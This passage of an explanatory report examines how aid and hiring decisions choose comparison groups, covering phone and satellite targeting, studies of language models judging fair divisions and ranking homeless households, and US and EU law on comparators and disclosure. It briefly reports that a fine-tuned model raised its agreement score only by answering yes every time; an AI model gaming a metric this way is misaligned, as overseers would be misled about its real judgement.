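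The main argument for using phone records is that they cost less. For a programme like Togo's, Aiken and colleagues estimate that a proxy means test would cost about $312,000 and phone-based selection about $47,000. With a budget of $5 million, that leaves $78 for each recipient under the proxy means test and $82 under the phone system. They also estimate the total benefit, counting a dollar as worth more to a poorer household. In Togo, phone records achieved 68% of the benefit of perfect, costless selection, and the proxy means test 66%. In Bangladesh, where household visits were cheaper and phone records less accurate, the proxy means test achieved 59% and phone records 45%.

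Phone records therefore look best when a programme has to screen many people on a small budget. But a higher total benefit doesn't help a poor household that the phone system misses, because the extra $4 goes to the households it selects.

### Satellite maps and relative wealth

Satellite images show roads, lights and buildings, which help to distinguish towns from villages. A poverty map made from them can therefore look accurate for a whole country but do little to separate rich places from poor ones within its towns or countryside. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) found that such maps are less effective within urban or rural areas than nationally, and examined how errors between urban and rural areas could distort aid policies.

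Suppose two town neighbourhoods have wealth of 30 and 90, and two villages have 20 and 50. A map that scores both neighbourhoods at 60 and both villages at 35 gets the averages right. But if there is money for two places, a national ranking based on the map selects both villages, so the village with 50 gets aid ahead of the neighbourhood with 30. Separate quotas for town and countryside would prevent that error, but the map still wouldn't show which neighbourhood or which village is poorer.

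An area ranking can be weak within a small region. The Bangladesh ranking in the table above used a deprivation index that combines official statistics with satellite data on lights and buildings. It found only 24% of the poorest households, compared with 21% by chance.

Comparing countries creates another problem. The Relative Wealth Index, developed by researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, uses satellite images and other data to estimate how wealthy a place is relative to others in the same country. In simplified form, such an index is

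index = (local wealth − national average) / national standard deviation

Suppose one country has average wealth of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, so a place with 250 is one standard deviation above average and scores 1. Another country has an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300, so a place with 700 scores −1. An agency that paid the places with the lowest scores across the two countries would choose the second place over the first, although the second is almost three times as rich.

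To compare the two places, the agency needs each country's average and standard deviation in a common unit, such as consumption adjusted for prices. These may not be enough if the index is built from possessions, because the weight on each possession can depend on the country. A bicycle might indicate wealth in one country and poverty in another. An agency that believes it owes the same help to equally poor people on both sides of a border can't act on that belief with a relative index alone.

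## Tests of language models as judges of allocations

A language model can answer as soon as someone describes a case, whereas a formula or a satellite map can rank people only after someone has collected data and decided how to weight it. An office that has neither the data nor the time could therefore be tempted to use a model. Whoever writes the description then strongly influences the comparison group, because the model usually has no other information about what other people received.

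### When the model can see the other shares

Han and colleagues could compare their models with people because an earlier study had asked people the same pirate questions. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) put the questions to 150 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers lived in the United States or Canada and earned $1 each regardless of their answers. Each worker belonged to one of five groups of 30 and answered ten questions. Han and colleagues gave every model each worker's ten questions in the same order, which produced about 1,500 answers per model.

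| Group | Other pirates' shares | How the others value the bundles | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden | Hidden | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | Visible | Hidden | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Visible | Hidden | Would you keep your share or swap? |
| 4 | Visible | Visible | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Visible | Visible | Would you keep your share or swap? |

Groups 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pirate can see how the others split the rest of the treasure. Han and colleagues compared the two groups on equal numbers of three kinds of share. The first kind was proportional, meaning the pirate got at least a quarter of the treasure by their own valuation. The second was worth less than a quarter, but a single extra item would have brought it up to a quarter. The third was also worth less than a quarter, but at least as much as the pirate could guarantee themselves by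 sorting the treasure into four piles and taking the worst.

| Shares judged acceptable | Only own share visible | All shares visible |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 36% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% |

The last three, the study's advanced reasoning models, all became stricter when they were shown the other shares. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, accepted only about 4 of the 600 shares of the two weaker kinds across all five groups, so nearly everything it accepted in groups 1 and 2 must have been proportional. It therefore accepted almost every proportional share when the others were hidden and little more than half when they were visible. A pirate with a proportional share may still value a shipmate's share more, and a model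 that checks for envy can usually detect this only when it is shown the other shares.

Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, changed in the opposite direction. To reach 69%, it must have accepted more than half of the shares worth less than a quarter, which it had almost always rejected when the other shares were hidden. The extra information doesn't seem to justify this, because a pirate with less than a quarter can already work out that somebody else has more than a quarter. Perhaps Phi-4 accepted these shares because it was shown that another pirate had even less.

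The small rise among people was not statistically significant, but with only 30 workers in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Hosseini and colleagues had reported that people find their shares fairer when they can see everyone's. But they compared all the questions in each group, and only group 1 included very small and very large shares, while only group 2 included envy-free ones. Han and colleagues ran a better test by comparing the same kinds of share in both groups.

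If benefits software behaved like these models, adding the neighbours' awards to a relief office's prompt would increase approvals from one model and reduce them from another, even though no award had changed.

### Agreement with people and the preference for envy-free shares

Across all five groups, the models' answers matched the corresponding worker's between 55% (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% (Phi-4) of the time, with GPT-5.6-Terra at 61%. Answering yes or no by coin toss would match about half the time. The models matched the workers most often when the share was very small or worth more than half the treasure. People also agreed most with one another in those cases.

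Han and colleagues tried to improve agreement by training Phi-4 on the workers' answers. Its score rose on the acceptability questions in which all shares were visible, but only because it began to answer yes every time. People had said yes to 73% of those questions, so always answering yes matched most of their answers.

People and models ranked the kinds of share in roughly the same order, but most models' acceptance rates varied much more from kind to kind. People accepted 81% of envy-free shares, 66% of proportional ones and between 39% and 48% of the weaker kinds. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free share, 47% of the proportional ones and less than 5% of each weaker kind. Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-70B accepted envy-free shares about as often as people did.

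Such strictness can be a problem when goods can't be split. If an office has one flat and two families want it, one family will envy the other whoever gets it. Han and colleagues warn that a model that applies an exact standard may reject awards that the people it represents would have accepted.

### Asking about an acceptable share or a swap

When every share was visible, people found 73% of shares acceptable but would keep only 31% when the question offered a swap. Both studies count a refusal to swap as a sign that the person thinks the share is fair, which is doubtful because someone can be content with a share and still prefer a bigger one.

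GPT-5.6-Terra hardly distinguished between the two questions. It found 30% of shares acceptable and kept 26%, which suggests that it considered a share acceptable roughly when no other share was better. DeepSeek-R1 found only 25% acceptable but kept 46%. In group 5, where it could see how a swap would affect the other pirate, it made only 35% of the available swaps that would have left it better off and the other pirate worse off. People made 72% of these swaps and GPT-5.6-Terra made 99%.

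People also made 17% of the available swaps that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, while most models made none. Generosity could explain this, but the workers, who were paid a flat dollar, may also have misread some of the numbers.

Han and colleagues had another language model label the standards used in the written reasoning of Phi-4, DeepSeek-70B and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the most common standard and how often the three models used it. It leaves out envy-free allocations, for which the models mostly cited the absence of envy, whatever the question.

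| Visible to the model | Question | Most common standard |
|---|---|---|
| Own share only | Acceptable? | At least a quarter (75–100%) |
| All shares | Acceptable? | At least a quarter (28–47%) |
| All shares and how the others value them | Acceptable? | No envy (56–95%) |
| All shares, with or without the others' valuations | Swap? | Own gain (65–97%) |

The change between the second and third rows is odd, because whether a pirate feels envy depends only on that pirate's own valuations, which appear in both versions. The example prompts suggest that a missing total may explain it. The second row's version states what the whole treasure is worth to the pirate, and the third row's version omits this. Without the total, a model would have to add up four bundles before it could check whether the pirate's share is worth at least a quarter, but it could check for envy by looking for a bundle the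 pirate values more than their own.

Small changes in wording also affected the models' judgments. Models approved fewer shares when the question used "fair" instead of "acceptable", and fewer when it was about the whole allocation instead of the pirate's own share. The advanced reasoning models were less sensitive to the change from "acceptable" to "fair".

Han and colleagues conclude that a system takes its fairness criterion from how someone poses the decision, even if nobody states the criterion. They advise designers to treat the question as part of the system and to have the model report the criterion it applied along with its recommendation. This takes little effort and is worth doing. But the evidence about criteria comes from three of the older models, and they did not test whether a model's report of its criterion would match its decisions. An office could check by asking the model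 about the same award in both ways and seeing whether the verdict stays the same.

### Dividing goods among other people

Han and colleagues' models judged their own shares, whereas benefits software judges other people's. This difference may matter, because *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* found that models, unlike people, divided the same goods differently when they were one of the recipients.

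Some researchers have tested models as outside judges in a game where one player divides 30 units of money with another, and a third party can pay to punish the divider. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that people punished more often as the split became more unequal. The models, which included GPT-3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, punished at a high rate once the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, and the rate stayed there as the split became more unequal. In a similar game in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), DeepSeek-v3 often punished unequal splits, but Qwen-2.5 rarely did.

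Making a division is harder than judging one. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models small problems in which several standards of fairness conflict. In one example, Mia values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and Tom values them at 35, 40 and 25. A division may leave an item unassigned.

| Mia gets | Tom gets | Mia's value | Tom's value | Standard met |
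|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 | 40 | No envy |
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 | 35 | Equal values |
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 | 40 | Highest total |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 | 65 | Best for the worse-off person |

We check for envy by asking whether Mia values Tom's items more than her own, and for equal values by comparing how much she values her items with how much Tom values his. In the second row the values are equal, but Mia would rather have Tom's item, which she values at 45.

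In a questionnaire for an earlier study, people often chose divisions that gave everyone equal value. In one problem, about a third of them proposed the only such division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. But when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of possible divisions for the same problem, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the equal one more than 80% of the time. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro still hardly ever picked the equal division in any of the menu problems.

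GPT-4o and Claude seem to have favored equal divisions but had difficulty finding them. Their explanations described handing out items one by one to whoever valued them most, and often contained mistakes in comparing values. Newer models are probably better at finding equal divisions. The result still shows that asking a model to propose an award can lead to a different idea of fairness than asking it to choose between awards.

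Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test with tens of thousands of randomly generated problems. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide objects "fairly" and scored each division in two ways. The first score compares the total value people get from their bundles with the highest total possible. The second measures how close the division comes to leaving nobody envious when one item is ignored in each envied bundle. If the worst-treated person values their own bundle at 35 and someone else's, without the ignored item, at 100, the score is 35%.

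On average, the three models achieved 92% to 94% of the highest total but scored only 17% to 36% on envy. A standard algorithm that the division website Spliddit has used achieved 86% of the highest total and scored 100% on envy. The models sacrificed the most fairness when some people gave much higher numbers than others. In a typical problem, one person might value the objects at an average of 30 each and another at 70, so the easiest way to raise the total is to give most of them to the second person. An office that asked a model to divide aid by applicants' stated need could end up rewarding the people who used the biggest numbers. The models divided goods more fairly in real problems from Spliddit, where each person's values add up to 1,000.

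This looks like the opposite of the strong preference for envy-free shares in the pirate study, but the tasks are very different. A pirate only has to find the largest of four numbers. Cookson and colleagues told the models to divide objects, typically 15 among five people, without writing out any reasoning, so the models may have done what was easiest to compute.

Stating the goal more precisely helped. When Cookson and colleagues defined the envy standard and called it fairness, the models' divisions became fairer but still got worse as people's totals moved apart. When they set the same standard as a mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or goods, GPT-4o's and Gemini's divisions no longer got worse in this way, but Claude still favoured the highest total. An office that knows exactly which standard it wants can benefit from stating it this precisely, although it could also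 use the ordinary algorithm, which always meets that standard.

### Ranking homeless households

Han and colleagues list among the limits of their study that these problems leave out need, merit and past disadvantage. Housing decisions depend heavily on need, and in *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested models on records from homelessness services in St. Louis.

The researchers had questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. They gave a model two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term place, while the other got emergency shelter. They asked about a random 40% of the possible pairs, roughly 97,000 for families alone, and combined the answers into a ranking. They did this twice with each of two models.

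The two rankings from the same model often had little in common. Their correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlations with the official vulnerability scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. Critics say those scores are biased against some groups and oversimplify people's needs, so disagreeing with them is not necessarily a mistake, but inconsistency between a model's own rankings is harder to defend. Whether a household had left a question blank also affected some of the rankings, with no consistent pattern between runs.

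To keep the records confidential, Pokharel and colleagues used only small models that ran on their own computers, so we can infer little from these results about the best models. They also tested larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ten pairs of households from published data. These models usually gave the same answer when shown the same pair again. But they favoured the household more likely to become homeless again in some pairs and the less likely one in others. Untrained people had been similarly inconsistent in an earlier experiment.

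When the models were given only the predicted risks, each applied one approach consistently. All but GPT-3.5 favoured the household at lower risk, although American homelessness services are supposed to put the most vulnerable first. As with the pirates, the information in the prompt affected which standard the model applied.

A follow-up, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, examined circular judgments, in which a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. They measured consistency with a coefficient that, for a large pool, is approximately

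consistency = 1 − 4 × (share of all sets of three that are circular)

Coin tosses would make a quarter of the sets circular and give a score of 0. If a tenth are circular, the score is 0.6.

When a model's judgments are circular, the choice of comparison group can change which household comes first. Suppose households A and B live in Hill, households C and D live in Port, and the office ranks households by how many others the model puts them ahead of. The model puts A ahead of B, B ahead of both C and D, and both C and D ahead of A. A comes first when the office ranks Hill alone. In the joint ranking, B has two wins and A has one, so B overtakes A although neither household has changed. If the model's judgments were never circular, adding Port could not reverse the order of two Hill households.

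The researchers found that as the pool grew, repeated rankings agreed more closely, but the share of circular sets stayed about the same. The smaller pools were random samples of the full one, so their share of circular sets should be about the same whatever their size. The steady share therefore doesn't show what would happen if an office added a different sort of household, such as those from a richer district.

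Llama 3 made the fewest circular judgments in all four sets of cases, three of homeless households and one of emergency patients. Qwen 2.5 made the most in three of the four sets, yet its rankings were the most consistent across repeated runs in all four. Getting similar rankings from repeated runs therefore doesn't show that a model's judgments are coherent. A model with a steady bias against some group could pass the checks for both circularity and repeatability.

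### Changing the comparison group itself

No published test appears to keep a person's award the same while comparing it first with coworkers' awards, then with a region's and then with a country's. *neuralFOMO* (2025), which looks for envy-like preferences in models competing with peers, argues that earlier benchmarks ignored decisions made under social comparison.

The closest tests change what the other people are called. Cookson and colleagues had models divide heirlooms among siblings or machines among teams at a company, and the divisions stayed much the same. Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees. Most verdicts changed little, but some changed more when four refugees divided disaster supplies and each model saw only its own share. Phi-4 accepted 27% of proportional shares, compared with 100% for pirates. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more lenient,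 accepting 43% of shares that met only the four-piles standard, up from 7% for pirates. These prompts also replaced treasure with tents and food, so it is unclear whether the models reacted to the people or the goods.

In all these versions, the model compared the same number of recipients with the same valuations. A direct test could describe the Port household on 110, which gets no grant under the joint ranking, and ask whether that is fair. One version would list the incomes and grants in Port, another those in Hill, and a third those in both districts. A fourth would mention no other households and ask the model which comparison it had made, since people who ask a model such questions may not think to name a comparison group. Researchers would need to run the test on current models, because none of the studies here includes the strongest ones available at the end of 2026.

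## Legal rules on comparators and on telling people about them

Someone who takes an employer to court over unequal treatment usually has to name a comparison group, while a person who asks a language model about an award can leave it unstated. Lawyers use the term "comparator" for a single person or case, real or hypothetical, with which the comparison is made. Courts have argued for decades about how closely a comparator must resemble the person complaining. Most of the legal rules on comparators come from employment law, and applicants for public benefits have far fewer to rely on.

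### Finding a similar colleague

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers rarely admit to a biased motive, so a worker often tries to show that the employer treated a "similarly situated" colleague of another race or sex better. The Supreme Court set out a framework for this kind of indirect proof in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), but lower courts disagree about how similar the colleague must be.

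In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia required comparators to be similar to the plaintiff "in all material respects". Jacqueline Lewis, a Black detective, lost her job after her doctor advised against a Taser shock her department required as training. She pointed to two white male officers who had failed fitness tests and been given 90 days to correct the problem. The court rejected both as comparators, largely because their cases involved different requirements. Her claim went ahead later that year on other evidence. The appeals court in Chicago is less strict. In *Coleman v. Donahoe* (2012), it asked only whether the employees had enough in common for a meaningful comparison.

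A strict test stops courts from treating every difference in outcome as discrimination, but it leaves a worker in a one-person job without a comparator. It also works poorly for software. A program that applies one formula to everybody treats people with identical inputs identically, so a rejected applicant will seldom find a nearly identical applicant who succeeded. Suppose the relief office uses the district ranking, most people in Hill are Black and most people in Port are white. If the Hill household on 80 cites the Port household on 110, which got a grant, the office can reply that households in different districts are not similarly situated, but that reply assumes the point in dispute.

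### Choosing the pool and the stage

American law also allows claims about whole groups. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless the needs of the job justify it. The Supreme Court adopted this doctrine in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The usual first check is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies issued in 1978. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest rate for any group as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

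The rule compares only applicants, so a firm whose reputation keeps Black workers from applying could have a perfect ratio. The guidelines make an exception for employers that discourage applicants, and courts sometimes compare a workforce with the local labour market instead. They then have to decide where that market ends. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a district near St Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the surrounding county and the city together, but only 5.7% in the county alone. At 15.4%, the district would have hired about 62 Black teachers, and chance would almost never reduce that to 15. At 5.7%, it would have hired about 23, and chance could plausibly explain the shortfall. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the city belonged in the comparison.

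*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned which stage of a selection process to compare. The state gave a written test to candidates for promotion to supervisor, and 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. It then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white candidates. The Court held that this final result was no defence, because the law protects individuals and those who failed the test never reached the later stage. An auditor who looked only at final outcomes would have found no disadvantage to Black candidates.

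### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires impact ratios for hiring software. These compare each category's rate with that of the most selected or highest-scoring category. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer may keep using the tool whatever the ratios are. The employer must have had the tool audited within the past year, notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it, and publish an audit summary. The summary must give the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, and the rates and ratios.

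If the auditor leaves out a very small category, the summary must still give that category's size and rate, along with the auditor's reason. A reader can therefore calculate the missing ratio.

It is harder to tell whether the people in the audit resemble the firm's own applicants. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' data if it has never used the tool, or on pooled data if it has used the tool and contributed its own data. If a tool works badly for women at one warehouse but well for them at nine offices, the pooled ratio could look fine, and the warehouse could publish that ratio.

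Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, describes a check of 391 employers in which student investigators found 18 reports and 13 notices. A missing report does not prove a violation, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. The city department responsible for enforcement checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When New York's state comptroller reviewed that enforcement in December 2025, auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, perhaps because applicants didn't know employers were using the software.

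### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal policy has turned against group comparisons of this kind. President Trump rejected disparate-impact liability in Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal outcomes. Under the opinion, an employer can justify a test by showing that it is reasonable or useful, or helps to serve a valid business purpose. A claimant has to prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcomes and identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer with less inequality, so a low impact ratio would be only a small part of a case.

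The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It does not amend Title VII or end claims brought by private individuals or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Employers therefore face conflicting pressures. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates their decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

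The EEOC, the main federal agency behind the four-fifths rule, may soon stop supporting it. The agency plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, and the federal agenda projected final action in November 2026 with effect from January 2027, National Law Review reports. The EEOC has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines, but some have dropped disparate impact themselves. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July 2026, ABC News reported, and the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

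In July 2026 the EEOC also proposed to end the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. Without these reports, outsiders would find it much harder to compare a firm with others in its industry, whichever legal test applied.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that civil rights law is one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems to account, because it requires a screening device to measure what the job needs. An expert could check whether a device does this without comparing groups, but people often suspect a problem only after seeing a comparison, as with the Apple credit limits.

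### Equal pay across jobs, employers and time

By contrast, the European Union's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, widens the range of people a worker may use for comparison. It requires equal pay for men and women who do the same work or work of equal value. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put it into national law.

To decide whether different jobs have equal value, an employer or court looks at skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, plus any other factors relevant to the job. Suppose a job evaluation gives a school cook 40, 20, 30 and 20 points on these four factors and a refuse collector 25, 40, 15 and 30. Both total 110, so the cook can compare her pay with the refuse collector's although their work has little in common. The result depends on the weights, because if the evaluators doubled the points for effort, the refuse collector would score 150 and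 the cook 130, and she could no longer use the collector as a comparator.

The comparison can also extend beyond one employer if a single source, such as a collective agreement or a parent company, sets the pay of both workers. This follows earlier rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Lawrence v Regent Office Care* (2002), women employed by private contractors to clean schools or prepare school meals in North Yorkshire wanted to compare their pay with that of council employees. The Court refused because no single body was responsible for the difference and able to correct it. The directive keeps this limit, so an organisation can still prevent such comparisons by outsourcing low-paid jobs to a firm that sets its own pay.

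Comparators need not work at the same time either. In *Macarthys v Smith* (1980), a stockroom manager earned £50 a week and her male predecessor had earned £60. The Court allowed her to compare herself with him but not with a hypothetical man, because it wanted evidence about work that somebody had actually done. Where no real comparator exists, the directive now lets a worker use statistics or other evidence of how the employer would have treated someone of the other sex in a comparable situation, which helps women in jobs that no man has held.

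### The right to know the average

Workers may ask for their own pay level and the average pay of men and women in their category, meaning those who do the same work or work of equal value. According to the law firm King & Spalding (2026), employers must tell workers about this right every year. Larger employers must also report their pay gaps. They must review pay jointly with workers' representatives if the average gap in any category is at least 5% and they neither justify it objectively nor correct it within six months.

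The employer usually draws up the categories, sometimes with workers' representatives, and can miss a pay gap by drawing them too narrowly. Suppose eight men and two women pick goods in a warehouse for €20 an hour, and two men and eight women pack them for €18. If pickers and packers are separate categories, neither category has a pay gap. But if the two jobs are of equal value, they belong in one category, where men average €19.60 and women €18.40, a gap of 6%. The directive requires objective, gender-neutral criteria for the categories, so a worker could challenge the split, but she would first have to know that it had affected the result.

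National laws define comparison groups differently. Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026) describes an Italian law that ties equal work to the job levels in national collective agreements and presumes that those levels comply. This saves employers from evaluating every job, but it will make it harder for workers to challenge an agreement that undervalues women's jobs. Slovakia allows comparisons between workers of the same sex. Poland's law still leaves working conditions out of the test of equal value.

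Privacy also limits the right to information. If a category contains only one man, the men's average is his salary. Deloitte reports that under Bulgaria's bill such information would go to a union or the equality body, while under France's the request would be refused. Germany's existing 2017 law also lets employers refuse when people in the comparator group could be identified. It gives the right to information only in workplaces with more than 200 employees.

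The table shows the position on 20 November 2026, more than five months after the deadline.

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| In force | Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia, Spain |
| Partly in force | Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Poland |
| Adopted but not in force | Finland |
| Bill before parliament | Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Netherlands, Romania |
| Draft only | Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Portugal, Sweden |
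| No published text | Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Slovenia |

Workers may not yet have all the rights in a law that is in force. Lithuania's right to pay information, for example, starts only in January 2027. Sweden's government has said that it doesn't intend to present its draft and wants the directive reopened. The European Commission had not begun formal proceedings against any late state by mid-September, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026).

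### Whether software can apply the European test

The choices in these cases would be hard to write into a program. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that EU non-discrimination law depends on "contextual equality". Judges decide in each case which groups to compare, what disadvantage matters, how large a gap has to be and what evidence is good enough. The Court of Justice has never set a general threshold like four-fifths, so a developer can't look up the correct test.

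In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice recommended looking at both the people who met a requirement and those who didn't. The case concerned a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, and the Court did not think the difference looked considerable. But 31.1% of women failed to meet it, compared with 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to go unprotected.

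Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a summary statistic on the same principle, conditional demographic disparity, as a minimum standard of evidence in cases about automated systems. In its simplest form, a disparity exists for people with attributes R if

D_R > A_R

D_R is a group's share of the people refused, and A_R is its share of the people who got the benefit. Under the relief office's joint ranking, Port's households make up three-quarters of those refused and one-quarter of those paid, which is a disparity against Port. Among households with incomes below 100, the conditional version shows no disparity under the joint ranking and one against Hill under the district ranking, as the impact ratio does.

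The statistic gives courts the same kind of evidence from case to case and leaves judges to decide whether a disparity is illegal. One objection is that this only moves the dispute from the choice of comparator to the choice of condition. An employer accused of blocking women's promotion could condition on job grade, and the disparity might vanish because the discrimination occurred in how grades were assigned. Someone who tries enough conditions will probably find one that gives the answer they want. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell can reply that they meant to leave this choice to judges, who can hear arguments about it. That is a good answer in court, but an agency that monitors thousands of decisions a week has to choose the conditions long before any judge sees a case.

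### What a benefits applicant can demand to know

The pay directive gives workers a figure for their comparison group, but it doesn't cover people applying for grants. In the EU, these applicants can use the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

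The company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied to the person's data, but it doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If it claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority can examine the material in private, according to Data Protection Hub. An agency can't necessarily escape these duties by buying scores from a contractor. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

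The 2025 ruling does not expressly require anyone to name a comparison group, and the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Under the district ranking, the relief office could truthfully tell the Hill household on 80 that it would have received a grant if its income were below 60. The household could check its income against that figure, but it would not learn that the office had ranked it only against other households in Hill, or that a household on 110 in Port had been paid. Without knowing this, it could not challenge the choice of district. There is therefore a strong argument that an agency that ranks people must tell them whom it compared them with, because the ranking is part of the procedure it applied, though a court would still have to accept it.

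The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The right formally took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed the rules that define and govern listed high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter, until 2 December 2027, so an agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk before then. The comparison group seems an obvious "main element" of a ranking, but the Act doesn't mention it.

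In South Africa, campaigners challenged an automated benefits system without disputing any comparison between applicants. The Social Relief of Distress grant, worth R370 (about $23) a month, was for people with no income and no other grant. Automated checks of bank accounts and government databases decided who qualified. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that about 16 million people received the grant at the start and 5.6 million in 2022, although the government put the target group at about 18.3 million. The system could treat any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money held for a relative. Applicants could appeal only online.

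In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the appeal had not been heard by late August 2026. The income test did not compare applicants with one another, so these applicants had no comparison group to ask about. They needed to know which deposit the system had counted, and they needed a way to show a person that it was a loan.

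## Ways to choose and disclose a comparison group

The South African scheme tested each applicant against a fixed income limit, but an office that ranks households has to decide which ones to rank together, and the law seldom specifies this. Researchers have suggested several ways to choose a comparison group, mostly for decisions about loans and pay. The dispute over the fourth grant in Hill and Port shows how much each method can settle.

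### People with the same kind of claim

*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing only people who have the same moral claim to a benefit, because a gap between people with different claims may be justified. The claim could rest on need, contribution or responsibility, depending on what the benefit is for.

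In one example, a bank wants to know whether it treats men and women fairly, and the borrowers' representatives agree that only people who would repay a loan have a claim to one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay, and the bank lends to 64 of those men, 48 of those women and nobody else. Among all applicants, 64% of men and 48% of women get loans. Among people who would repay, both rates are 80%, so by this standard the bank has treated men and women equally. The standard is hard to apply in practice because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

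Hertweck and colleagues also want to stop auditors from creating artificial groups. They accept a group only if membership is a plausible cause of inequality in the prediction or the outcome. This condition is a practical safeguard, not a proof. Districts easily meet it because where people live affects which jobs they can reach.

If the grant is for households with incomes below 100, the comparison excludes the household on 110. If it is meant to cushion sudden losses, the comparison excludes the household on 80 instead. The proposal can't settle the dispute until someone states the grant's purpose, but it does require the office to state it.

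### People in similar circumstances

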